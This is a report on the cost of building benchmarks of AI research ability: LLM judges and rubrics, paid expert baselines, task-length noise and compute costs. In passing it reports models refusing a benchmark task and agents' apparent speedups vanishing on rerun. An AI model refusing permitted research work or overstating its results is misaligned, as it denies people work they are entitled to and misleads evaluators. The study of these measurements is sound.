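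To test whether the judge could be trusted, the team needed human-graded submissions. They made partial replications of five papers, either from scratch or by altering the original authors' code, and graded every requirement by hand. Grading just one submission per paper would take 60 hours and cost $6,000 at 12 hours each, and could easily cost several times as much at tens of hours each. These estimates exclude the work of making the replications.

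The team measured the judge's agreement with these human grades using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that are correct) and recall (the share of true passes that the judge finds).

| Judge | Cost per submission | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
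| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |
| Human expert | $1,200 (estimate) | 1 (by assumption) |

The o3-mini judge was best at assessing whether results matched (0.94) and worst at assessing whether code was correct (0.72), which is a weakness because about 44% of the benchmark's requirements concern code.

An F1 score of 0.83 may be better than it sounds, since experts also disagree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of professional reasoning tasks, two experts grading with the same rubric scored only 0.813 against each other. Research plans seem easier to grade. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), two people agreed on 88.4% of the yes-or-no questions about 30 plans, and a GPT-5 judge scored 0.937 against the final human grades. All the judges tested there were too lenient more often than too strict.

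Newer judges still make mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds substantial noise when leading models check detailed requirements. Taking a majority vote of several judgments helps, but each extra vote helps less. Lee and colleagues have GPT-6 Astra judge every follow-up paper four times and pass a requirement only if at least three judgments agree. This quadruples the judging cost. On 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times in 86.5% of cases, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

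A shorter rubric would save money on both writing and grading. Starace and colleagues tested this on one submission by merging requirements. With all 361 requirements, the judge, o3-mini, gave it 0.25. With 30 broader ones, grading cost a tenth as much and the score rose only to 0.30. With nine, the score was 0.48, and when the judge had to grade the whole submission at once, it gave a nearly perfect 0.93 to a mostly unsuccessful replication. A more reliable judge should need less detail, which would also save experts' time.

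### Rubrics that models write

Starace and colleagues also tried having models write the rubrics. OpenAI's o1 was good at summarizing papers but couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, and its long drafts were hard to review.

Later teams have had more success, often because they gave the model an answer to work from. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract a research goal and 10 grading items from each of a set of published papers. In a 225-hour study that also compared research plans, machine learning experts rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for a good plan. Grading with these items was less dependable, as the majority verdict of three leading models agreed only weakly with the human consensus (a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

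Other projects also rely on existing answers. *PaperGym* (2026) derives some of its criteria from a reference answer, and *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) shows the judge the original paper's figure. The builder of an original task has no existing answer to give the model.

For their unpublished follow-ups, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 turn each scientist's research direction and conditions for success into a task description and rubrics. The scientists then made 112 edits to the drafts for the 15 problems, about 7.5 per problem, which suggests much less writing than for a PaperBench rubric.

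To test the rubrics, the scientists reviewed AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had written each one. The rubrics covered all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had met its goal, and the judge agreed with every one. The rubrics also covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists listed, and the judge agreed on 83% of those covered. On scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%. The rubrics seem good at identifying failures, but no submission in the benchmark met all of its conditions, so the test can't show whether they can also identify a good paper.

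Results from other fields suggest that experts can't hand over much more of the work yet:

- *Missing standards.* For finance research questions, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) finds that earlier rubric generators name most of the criteria an expert would use but leave out the expected values. Its own method supplies the expert's criterion and value in 41% to 81% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On an unsolved problem, the expected value is exactly what nobody knows.
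- *Wordiness.* When a model expanded expert-written criteria for *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between human and model judges fell by 15–20%.
- *Instability.* *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had the same model write three rubrics for each programming task. Switching rubrics moved scores about four times as much as repeating the judgment with the same rubric. A builder who only reruns the judge would miss most of this variation.

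Human review of rubrics takes time even for ordinary office tasks. Models wrote the first drafts of the rubrics for *PPT-Eval* (2026), a set of PowerPoint tasks, but six experts still spent about 150 hours on them.

### Letting experts set the standard

Experts can also grade research directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 in model fees to answer each one. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the agent's papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

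An unpublished paper is a private reference solution that someone else has already paid for, and builders don't have to write a rubric. But careful reviewing takes an expert days, so the team could study only two papers. In the cost formula, relying on reviewers moves labor from G, a one-time cost per task, to c, a cost of every run. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The scores were so low that bias probably didn't decide the outcome, but it could matter for a better paper.

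Jaffe and Sherburn set the high point on each task from the best expert attempt, so they use no rubric or reference solution. This moves most of the cost to the human baseline runs. At least two experts attempt each task, at an average of $9,123 per run, so the runs cost about $18,200 or more per task. That is at least five times the estimated cost of designing and implementing the task.

A task may also be easier than real research if the agent can check its score while it works. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric and the validation data for four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

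The main measure, the compute multiplier, partly avoids the problem of scale by comparing how much experimental computing the model and the best expert need to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours of processor time and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Only the order of the scores matters, so a badly chosen starting solution wouldn't change the multiplier. Weak experts would change it, because if neither of the two people who attempt a task does well, a model will match the better one early and appear to have excellent judgment. A third expert makes this less likely and adds about $9,000 per task.

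## Paying experts to attempt the tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn report that the average TasteVal expert run costs $9,123. Nearly all of that is pay, since the full 40 hours on a graphics processor add only $100. To spend much less, an evaluator has to hire people who charge less, hire fewer people or give them less time, and any of these can weaken the human standard.

### How a human baseline run works

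In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, to calculate METR's first time horizons. METR's own staff made 249 of these attempts, on tasks that take seconds. Contractors made the other 558, which account for nearly all the hours and average about four and a half hours each.

METR's recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, requires no particular degree or employer. Applicants do a paid sample task that takes between 15 minutes and eight hours, and METR judges them on the result. At $100 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $800, even if METR rejects the applicant. The contractors who worked on the time-horizon paper had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

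According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), contractors attempting a task connect remotely to the same environment that the agents use and get the same instructions. They may search the web but not use language models. They can take breaks whenever they like, and METR excludes breaks from their recorded time. METR also records their screens and audio so that someone can check for cheating afterwards.

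METR's staff watched 50 of these recordings to see how people spent their time. In tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to forward a network port. Reading the instructions takes up a much smaller share of the time in a task that lasts days.

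METR's notice offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. METR calculates the bonuses from the average time baseliners take to finish the task. Anyone who succeeds gets $50 for each hour of that average, and whoever succeeds fastest gets another $100 an hour. If the task has a continuous score, the $100 bonus goes to the highest scorer instead. If nobody succeeds, the baseliners split that bonus.

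Suppose three people earning a base rate of $100 an hour complete a task in 6, 8 and 10 hours, an average of 8. The fastest gets $600 in base pay, a $400 success bonus and an $800 speed bonus, for a total of $1,800, or $300 an hour. The other two get only base pay and the success bonus, for totals of $1,200 and $1,400. METR pays $4,400 for 24 hours of work, or about $183 an hour, so a budget based on the base rate alone would be much too low.

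### Paying for attempts that fail

Kwa and colleagues used 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, or 62%. They dropped failures, attempts at tasks outside their selection, and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. The 62% is therefore not exactly a success rate, but it seems to be close to one, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a success rate of 61% for HCAST. Experts succeeded at least once on only 110 of the suite's 189 tasks.

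Many people failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. METR's pay scheme made this worse, because a stuck contractor could often earn more by making a quick guess or giving up, then moving on to a task with a better chance of a bonus.

To get one successful run, METR has to pay for more than one attempt on average. Suppose a task takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, and 62% of attempts succeed. If METR pays for failures too, and they last as long as successes, the base pay for one success is:

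20 × $100 / 0.62 ≈ $3,200

One successful 20-hour run costs about $3,200 before bonuses. The success bonus adds $1,000, and the speed bonus can add another $2,000, bringing the total to as much as $6,200.

People who give up early cost less than this. But the 62% comes mostly from much shorter tasks, and Kwa and colleagues report that success rates on longer ones were often below 50%. At a 40% success rate, the base pay rises to $5,000 and the maximum to $8,000. The calculation also leaves out screening and managing contractors.

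METR has paid its contractors a base rate of $50 to $100 an hour, so 2,529 hours would cost between $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses. Kwa's figure of over $150,000 for METR's total spending fits this range. In a September 2025 interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, another METR researcher, David Rein, was less sure and guessed between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for HCAST.

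A continuous score avoids some of this waste. RE-Bench, another METR suite, has seven machine learning research tasks, such as repairing a language model in which the numbers that represent its tokens have been scrambled. METR used the same pool of contractors and incentives, but gave them a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. It counted each task as eight hours long and set the success threshold at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

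Each RE-Bench attempt costs $800 in base pay, and METR can use the score of anyone who works for about the full time. However, this means that poor attempts lower the average instead of being excluded. METR also allowed AI tools in RE-Bench, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised the human scores.

### Why research tasks need scarcer people

Rein told AXRP that METR had fewer human attempts at its longer tasks because these need people with more specialized expertise, who charge more and fail more often. Machine learning research is both slow and specialized. Most experiments involve training a model and waiting for the result, so even a small project takes days. A good programmer new to the area can spend much of that time learning what a specialist already knows.

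Specialized knowledge makes a big difference even in ordinary software work. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from one of METR's code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Both solutions were good enough to use as they were, so the contractor was competent but didn't know the code.

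Mercor, a company that finds specialists for AI labs, offers human baseliners $75 to $90 an hour in its June 2026 job notice *ML Research Engineer*. Applicants need at least three years in machine learning, plus a top-100 university or a large technology company on their résumé. In a longer version, *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks (Train AI Models Part Time!)*, time in a PhD program counts but a master's degree doesn't. Applicants also need deep, hands-on expertise in at least one listed area, such as filtering large text collections, training models on a tight budget or working with low-resource languages. TasteVal's published nine-language task would require all three.

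Mercor lets each person attempt a task only once, which makes sense because someone who has already spent days on a problem knows which ideas work. The evaluator therefore needs a new specialist for every further attempt at the same task. Mercor's hourly rate is lower than METR's or TasteVal's, though the evaluator presumably pays more than the specialist receives.

University researchers can be far cheaper. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether research ideas from a language model work as well in practice as ideas from people. They had 43 researchers each carry out one idea, run all the experiments and write a short paper. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, or about $2,660 per project, excluding computing costs. At TasteVal's $119 an hour, the same hours would cost almost $12,300.

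Si and colleagues gave participants another reason to take part by letting them keep the projects and develop them into their own papers, which several did. A builder who wants to keep an original task secret can't offer this, and Mercor's baseliners have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The lower pay may have made it easier to quit. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. If a suite has only two or three experts per task, losing a third of them would leave some tasks with a single human attempt.

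### What TasteVal's experts cost

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people whose research experience was directly related to their tasks. The experts had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and wrote a short literature review. At that stage they had only a general summary of the problem. The reading probably makes the comparison with AI models fairer, since a model's training data already covers much of the literature.

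During the run, the expert takes the place of the model under test and works through the same coding agent, which isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Experts can't use AI for their own part of the work. They also can't stop early, because a run ends only when it reaches one of its two time limits.

The experts needed some practice with this setup. An AI monitor rejects any experiment description that is too vague for the coding agent to carry out without making research decisions. In the best expert runs, it rejected an average of 5.6 proposals, compared with about 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 processor hours than in the first 10. A rejected proposal uses no processor time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't see the rejections as clear evidence that the setup held people back. But the expert still has to rewrite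 the proposal, and the evaluator pays for that time.

The median expert worked 67 hours, which comes to about $7,970 at $119 an hour. No expert reached the 120-hour limit. Jaffe and Sherburn mention 24 human runs, so each expert made one, and the tasks averaged three runs each.

The $9,123 may or may not include the literature review. It covers pay, processor time and fees for the AI agents that assist the expert. If the agent fees were about $300, which is only a guess, roughly $8,700 is left for pay, or 73 hours, which is six hours more than the median run. The extra hours could be the literature review, or a few long runs may have pulled the average above the median. If the review isn't included, it adds $476 to $1,904 per expert.

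| Part of TasteVal | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and implementing tasks | 8 tasks × 30 hours × $119 | about $29,000 |
| Expert runs | 24 runs × $9,123 | about $219,000 |
| Literature reviews, if not already included | 24 experts × 4 to 16 hours × $119 | $11,000 to $46,000 |

The expert runs cost more than seven times as much as designing and implementing the tasks. If the design time were twice the 30 hours Jaffe and Sherburn estimate, the runs would still cost almost four times as much.

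At METR, by contrast, creating the tasks was the most expensive and difficult part, Rein said in the interview, though he expected human attempts to dominate eventually as tasks got longer. The difference makes sense because the cost of human attempts grows with task length, while much of the building work stays the same. If everyone earns the same hourly rate, three attempts of 10 hours each cost as much as 30 hours of design. METR's attempts averaged less than half that length, while TasteVal's were several times longer.

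Models are much cheaper to test. A run with Opus 5.5, the best model on TasteVal, costs an average of $282, including the coding agent and processor time. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but six runs on each of the other seven cost about $11,800 in total, not much more than one expert run. Opus 5.5 also did better than the experts, with a compute multiplier of 2.3. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that models might do even better if evaluators spent as much on each model run as on each expert run.

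### PaperBench's human attempts

PaperBench used a cheaper design in which most human attempts stopped early. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning, after screening résumés and giving applicants a technical test. Participants tried to replicate papers they felt confident about, making three independent attempts at each of four papers. They worked part-time, had one graphics processor each, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

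After a week, Starace and colleagues compared the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue, for up to three more weeks. If a full attempt takes 48 hours spread evenly over four weeks, this approach takes 72 hours per paper instead of 144 for three full attempts. Stopping two of three TasteVal experts a quarter of the way through would also halve the cost per task, from about $27,400 to $13,700.

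Picking the best person after a week risks dropping someone who would have finished with a better result. In PaperBench, human scores rose slowly at first, perhaps because people were still digesting the paper. OpenAI's o1 led early but made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it only after 24 hours. A careful researcher who spends the first week understanding the problem could easily lose to someone who starts coding right away.

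Three of the four papers had a human attempt that reached 48 hours. The 48 hours include time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, so participants may have been paid for fewer hours. On these three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The PaperBench comparison dates from early 2025, and newer models have since made it outdated. On TasteVal, o1 has a compute multiplier of 0.07, compared with 1 for the experts, while Opus 5.5 is well above 1. The comparison is still a useful example of how to organize human attempts, but it doesn't show that people are better at research than current models.

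### How the choice of people changes the standard

The four METR, OpenAI and P-Zero suites give people different rules and also turn their attempts into a standard in different ways.

| Suite | Time for each attempt | AI tools | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Paid for up to 8 hours | Not allowed | Average time of successful attempts |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | Allowed | Average score after 7 to 9 hours |
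| PaperBench | Up to four weeks, part-time | Allowed | Best of three attempts |
| TasteVal | 40 processor hours, within 120 clock hours | Coding agent only | Best of at least two attempts |

Taking the best attempt sets a higher standard than taking the average, and the standard rises with the number of experts who attempt the task. If an evaluator picks experts at random from a pool, the best of n will on average do better than a share n / (n + 1) of the pool. On average, the best of two is at the 67th percentile and the best of three at the 75th. A model could therefore appear worse at one task than another simply because more experts attempted the first.

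Jaffe and Sherburn compare the best expert on each task with the average over a model's runs. This favors the humans, because the best attempt is partly due to luck, and the same expert might do worse on a second try. Opus 5.5's result is therefore more impressive than if it had only beaten an average expert from the same group. But the best of about three recruits is not the best researcher in the field, and they found that human performance varied a lot.

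Recruitment can bias the time estimates for every task in the same direction. In its January note, METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. Slow baseliners make a task look longer than it is, which inflates the time horizon of any model that completes it. Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, since it removes the people who struggled most. METR could treat an eight-hour failure as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, but Rein thinks it would need more attempts per task to do this well.

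Motivation may matter as much as skill. METR's contractors had a 50% success rate on tasks about 1.5 hours long, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task and one might therefore expect that rate on eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low and attribute this largely to the pay scheme.

A LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how much the motivation of human baseliners could affect comparisons with AI. The post bases a model's time horizon on the task length at which its success rate falls below that of METR's baseliners. On this measure, Claude 4.5 Opus had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, meaning it had in effect caught up with them. But if well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon drops to 35.9 minutes. The post's author warns against taking the larger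 number literally and concludes that METR needs better human baselines.

TasteVal requires its experts to use their whole budget, so they can't make a quick guess and move on to better-paying work, which was a problem for METR. They can also take plenty of time to think between experiments. This improves the baseline but is expensive, because the evaluator pays for every hour of thinking.

Allowing AI tools also changes what the standard means. In 2024, a baseliner who used a chatbot was still doing most of the research. Today, the same person could give the task to a coding agent and submit its output. The evaluator would then be paying about $100 an hour to compare one AI system with another. Banning AI, however, would slow down the many researchers who no longer write all their own code. TasteVal's compromise, where people make the research decisions and an agent writes the code, seems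 better than either option, but it only works if the evaluator can enforce it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, recommends that evaluators state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Readers need these details to judge a claim that a model has beaten experts. The standard also calls for enough participants to avoid a noisy baseline, but paying that many experts is expensive for research tasks. Adding a fourth expert to every TasteVal task would cost about $73,000 in total, more than twice the cost of designing the whole suite, and would raise the expected standard only from the 75th percentile to the 80th.

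## Cheaper substitutes for human attempts

METR's time horizon depends on how long tasks take people, but most of METR's longest tasks have no measured human time. The suite that METR released in January 2026 has 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, and only five of them have measured times. The previous suite had 14 such tasks, six with measured times. The number of measured times probably didn't grow with the number of tasks because long attempts cost the most and fail most often.

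### Estimating how long a task takes

When no baseliner has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. Kwa and colleagues did this for 21 of their 169 tasks, using the lengths of similar tasks and the times quality testers took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still includes tester times among its sources. Tester times are cheap because the builder has already paid for the test. But a tester may have had hints or stopped to report faults, so the time isn't a reliable measure of the task's length.

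Estimates can be too high or too low. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four problems from SWE-bench Verified that annotators had expected to take under 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had assumed an engineer who knew the code a little, while the contractors were new to it, which explains part of the gap. Two longer problems took the contractors two to three hours, within the estimates of one to four hours.

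A professional with investment banking experience estimated that the finance tasks in *FrontierFinance* (2026) would take an average of 12.5 hours, assuming efficient work on familiar kinds of problem. The analysts who did them needed more than 18, with individual times from 6.5 to 35 hours. But in *APEX-Agents*, which also covers banking, the estimates were about a quarter too high. A builder therefore can't correct all estimates by the same factor.

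Language models can make the estimates too. The LessWrong post *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a model's guesses of human times and finds that time horizons double about every five months, fairly close to METR's seven. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead predicts human times from a difficulty scale, which it builds from AI models' results and calibrates against known human times. This avoids a new human study for every benchmark, but it still needs some human times. It also seems poorly suited to new research tasks, since a task that every model fails could be slightly or far too hard for them.

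### What a second attempt buys

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how noisy its task lengths are. It treats each measured time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor:

measured time = true length × e^ε

Here ε is a normally distributed random error with mean zero. METR compared people who had completed the same task and found that ε has a standard deviation of 0.78 for one successful attempt. For n attempts, METR takes the geometric mean of the times, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.78 / √n. For estimates, METR found a standard deviation of 1.05, using tasks that had an estimate first and a successful attempt later.

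In a normal distribution, 80% of values fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the center, so a single attempt is within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or 2.7, of the true length 80% of the time. METR rounds this factor to 3, and rounds the factor for an estimate from 3.8 to 4. The table applies the same calculation to a task whose true length is 20 hours. The costs are based on $100 an hour and a 62% success rate, and exclude bonuses.

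| Source of the time | Standard deviation | 80% of results fall within a factor of | Range for a 20-hour task | Cost of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 5 to 77 hours | None |
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 | 7 to 54 hours | $3,200 |
| Two | 0.55 | 2.0 | 10 to 41 hours | $6,400 |
| Three | 0.45 | 1.8 | 11 to 36 hours | $9,600 |

A guess costs almost nothing, yet it is a little more than half as precise as a single $3,200 attempt. Precision is inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation, which is 1.05 for a guess and 0.78 for an attempt, and 0.78² / 1.05² is 0.55.

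The squares also show that a builder with enough money for three successful attempts gains more by timing one person on each of three tasks than by timing three people on the same task. Replacing an estimate with one attempt lowers the square by 0.49, from 1.10 to 0.61. A second attempt lowers it by another 0.30, and a third by only 0.10.

These figures may make the estimates look more accurate than they are. METR could only check an estimate if someone had also completed the task, and the tasks that nobody has completed are probably harder to estimate. Averaging across contractors also removes only the differences between individuals, so adding a third contractor won't correct the result if unfamiliar code slows all of them.

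### What the noise does to time horizons

Noise in task lengths tends to make the best models look better than they are. Some tasks are rated among the longest in METR's suite only because someone overestimated their length or a baseliner was unusually slow. A model that completes one gets credit for a longer task than it really did.

METR tested the size of this effect on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon was about 12 hours. In one test, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

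The other test added more noise to the data. METR created 200 altered copies at each of several noise levels, recalculated the horizon, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contained raised the horizon on the fitted curve by about 57%. Removing the original noise should therefore divide the horizon by 1.57, giving 7 hours 38 minutes.

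This correction is very uncertain because it assumes that removing noise has an equal and opposite effect to adding it. In individual simulations, the same amount of extra noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR guesses that the best models' 50% time horizons should be about 30% lower, but it can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. The 80% time horizon is probably too low, perhaps by a fifth. For models before Opus 4.5, the effect on the 50% horizon is small.

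In METR's January note, Kwa had argued that noise of this kind hardly matters for the long-run trend. When he and his colleagues randomly changed every task length, the rate of progress stayed about the same. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so getting some lengths wrong by a factor of three doesn't change the slope much. Both findings can be true, because an error that is serious in a claim about one model can be small in a trend over six years. If horizons double every seven months, a horizon that is 30% too high puts a model less than four months ahead of its true place on the trend.

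Kwa adds that the tasks vary so widely in length that even errors correlated with length, such as overestimating long tasks more than short ones, wouldn't affect the doubling time much. But his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could be overestimating or underestimating all of them together. This could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025.

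A suite of original research tasks is less protected from such errors because its tasks are all long. Many of these suites also need a human score rather than a human time. Replacing TasteVal's experts with an estimate would mean guessing how low a loss a good researcher can reach in 40 processor hours. METR's noise figures don't measure how accurate such a guess would be.

### Borrowing results from contests and papers

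Some builders use results that people have already produced, which avoids both guessing and paying for new attempts. For MLE-bench in 2024, Chan and colleagues compared agents with the people on Kaggle's leaderboards. MLRC-Bench (2025) also takes its tasks from competitions, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *ResearchGym*. A leaderboard can supply far more human attempts than most evaluators could afford. But it usually doesn't show how much time or computing went into each entry, so the people and the agents may have had very different amounts of both.

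*ResearchGym* adapts its tasks from published papers. Its builders started with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025, narrowed them to 90 with a language model's help, and chose five by hand. They kept each paper's data, scoring code and older methods but removed the new method. The older methods' scores set the low end of the scale, and the published result is what the builders call a "soft upper bound" on human performance.

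The published result is free, but the builders still had to make it usable. They put each missing method back to check that it reproduced the published scores, then made sure the agent's copy contained no hint of it. They also blocked 160 web addresses where the agent might have found the paper. The comparison is also uneven, because the agent gets 12 to 24 hours and the paper's authors had no such limit.

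*ResearchGym* reports the agent's score divided by the published score, which can make a poor result look good. On a task about teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, the agent's best result was 86.0, or 93% of the published 92.5. But an older method supplied with the task scored 91.7. If that method counts as the starting solution on TasteVal's scale, the agent scores (86.0 − 91.7) / (92.5 − 91.7), or about −7.

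Builders of a wholly original task can't reuse a published human result in this way, because the solution is published along with the score. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished papers, but few researchers have a finished paper they are willing to hold back.

A builder could also hold a new contest. The competitions in MLE-bench offered an average of about $26,000 in prize money, which would pay for nearly three TasteVal expert runs. A contest might attract many more attempts than that, but it would make the problem public, and contestants often share their solutions afterwards.

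### Working out what past research cost

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which uses the history of a real research problem. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would make equal progress, and the agent is better value only below it. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

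To find out what this progress cost, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. They remembered spending 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the surrounding discussion. The model's total for the six records was 37% below the contributors' total, so METR scaled all the model's estimates up to match. The scaled estimates for the later records came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

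METR then gave agents running on six models the record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each for model fees and computing. The horizon is the spending x at which:

agent's speedup in percent = x / $2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, which corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3%. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored $0 because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions.

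METR estimates that people put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun, worth roughly $250,000. METR got a usable record of that work for the price of two interviews and some model fees. The agents' runs, at up to $10,000 each, probably cost far more than the human side of the comparison, whereas in TasteVal the human side cost more.

The weak point is the estimate of the human cost. METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking about the speedrun and discussing it. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours add 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the contributors reported for the six records. The interviews also don't include people who tried but never set a record. The horizon is very sensitive to the human cost, since raising the assumed cost of a 1% speedup from $1,000 to $10,000 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by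 120, from $120 to $14,400.

When the history of records is public, agents may also already know the answers. In earlier runs, METR started from a record set in November 2024, and Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements that people had made later. Starting from a recent record avoids this, but recent records already include some work by AI agents, which leaves fewer easy gains for the next agent. The measure will also stop working once agents give better value than people at every budget, because the two curves will no longer cross.

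An original task has no history to reconstruct, so its builder can't use this method. AI companies may be able to use it on their private optimization problems, because they know how much they have paid people to work on those problems.

### Leaving people out

The cheapest choice is to report no human result. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work to build. Having one independent person do every task would have taken about 3 hours per task at $15 an hour, or $4,950 in total. The team decided against it, although it would have added only a sixth to a third to the hours spent on construction.

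Instead, an author completed every task during construction, and the resulting files passed all the automatic checks. Gill and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are doable. They also used the editing history of some of the files to estimate how long the tasks take people. But the team had debugged the checks on these same files, so it isn't surprising that the files passed. Someone who did a task well in a different way might still fail the checks.

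To count as a full success, a submission must pass every check, and there are about 25 on average. In a sample of 100, the checks agreed with an expert 82% of the time. If each check wrongly rejected 2% of correct work, and these errors were independent, a perfect submission would pass all 25 with a probability of 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The best agent fully succeeded on less than 3% of the tasks. Without independent human attempts, nobody knows how far short of 100% a careful person would fall.

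Some AI research benchmarks also omit human attempts. *ResearchGym* criticizes MLGym and AstaBench for this because readers can't tell whether the agents are close to human ability. Omitting human attempts is much more tempting for original research tasks than for office work because it saves more money. It would have saved Jaffe and Sherburn about $219,000, compared with $4,950 for KNOWS. Jaffe and Sherburn could still have ranked the models against each other, but they couldn't have shown that Opus 5.5 does better than the experts.

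## Computing costs, trial runs and repair

About three experts attempted each TasteVal task, while AI models made as many as 120 attempts at it. A model's run costs far less than an expert's, but evaluators need many more model runs. They need another batch whenever a new model comes out or a task turns out to be faulty.

### What fits on one processor

Jaffe and Sherburn price processor time at $2.50 an hour, so the 40 hours in each run cost at most $100. They tested 20 models on eight tasks, with six runs per task:

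20 × 8 × 6 × 40 = 38,400 H100-hours

At $2.50 an hour, that is $96,000. The true figure is slightly lower because two models refused one task, which removes 12 runs. But the 40 hours exclude idle time, and a rented processor usually costs the same when it is idle. If a builder rented one for the full 120 hours of clock time in every run, the maximum would triple to $288,000.

A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at least $182 was model fees. If all 948 runs in the main experiment cost that much, the total was about $267,000, slightly more than the estimated $248,000 for designing the tasks and paying the experts. This total is a rough guess because model prices vary. Two side experiments, one with a single agent doing all the work and one with the metric hidden, added 96 runs.

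The fees depend partly on how the builder sets up the agents. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code instead of instructing a separate coding agent, it did about as well, and the average fees fell from $190 to $101 per run. Separating research judgment from coding therefore adds about $4,300 in fees for each model tested. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made better use of caching, where the provider charges less for text it has recently processed. This cut the fees for the model under test to about a fifth of what they had been, without affecting its performance.

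Builders keep costs down mainly by choosing small problems. *ResearchGym* uses only papers whose experiments fit on one graphics processor with at most 24 GB of memory and finish in about a day. This rules out most work on training large language models. The table below combines *ResearchGym*'s comparison of earlier suites with the limits in TasteVal.

| Suite | Processor memory | Time per run | Reported cost per run |
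|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | 12 GB | 12 to 24 hours | $10 to $20 |
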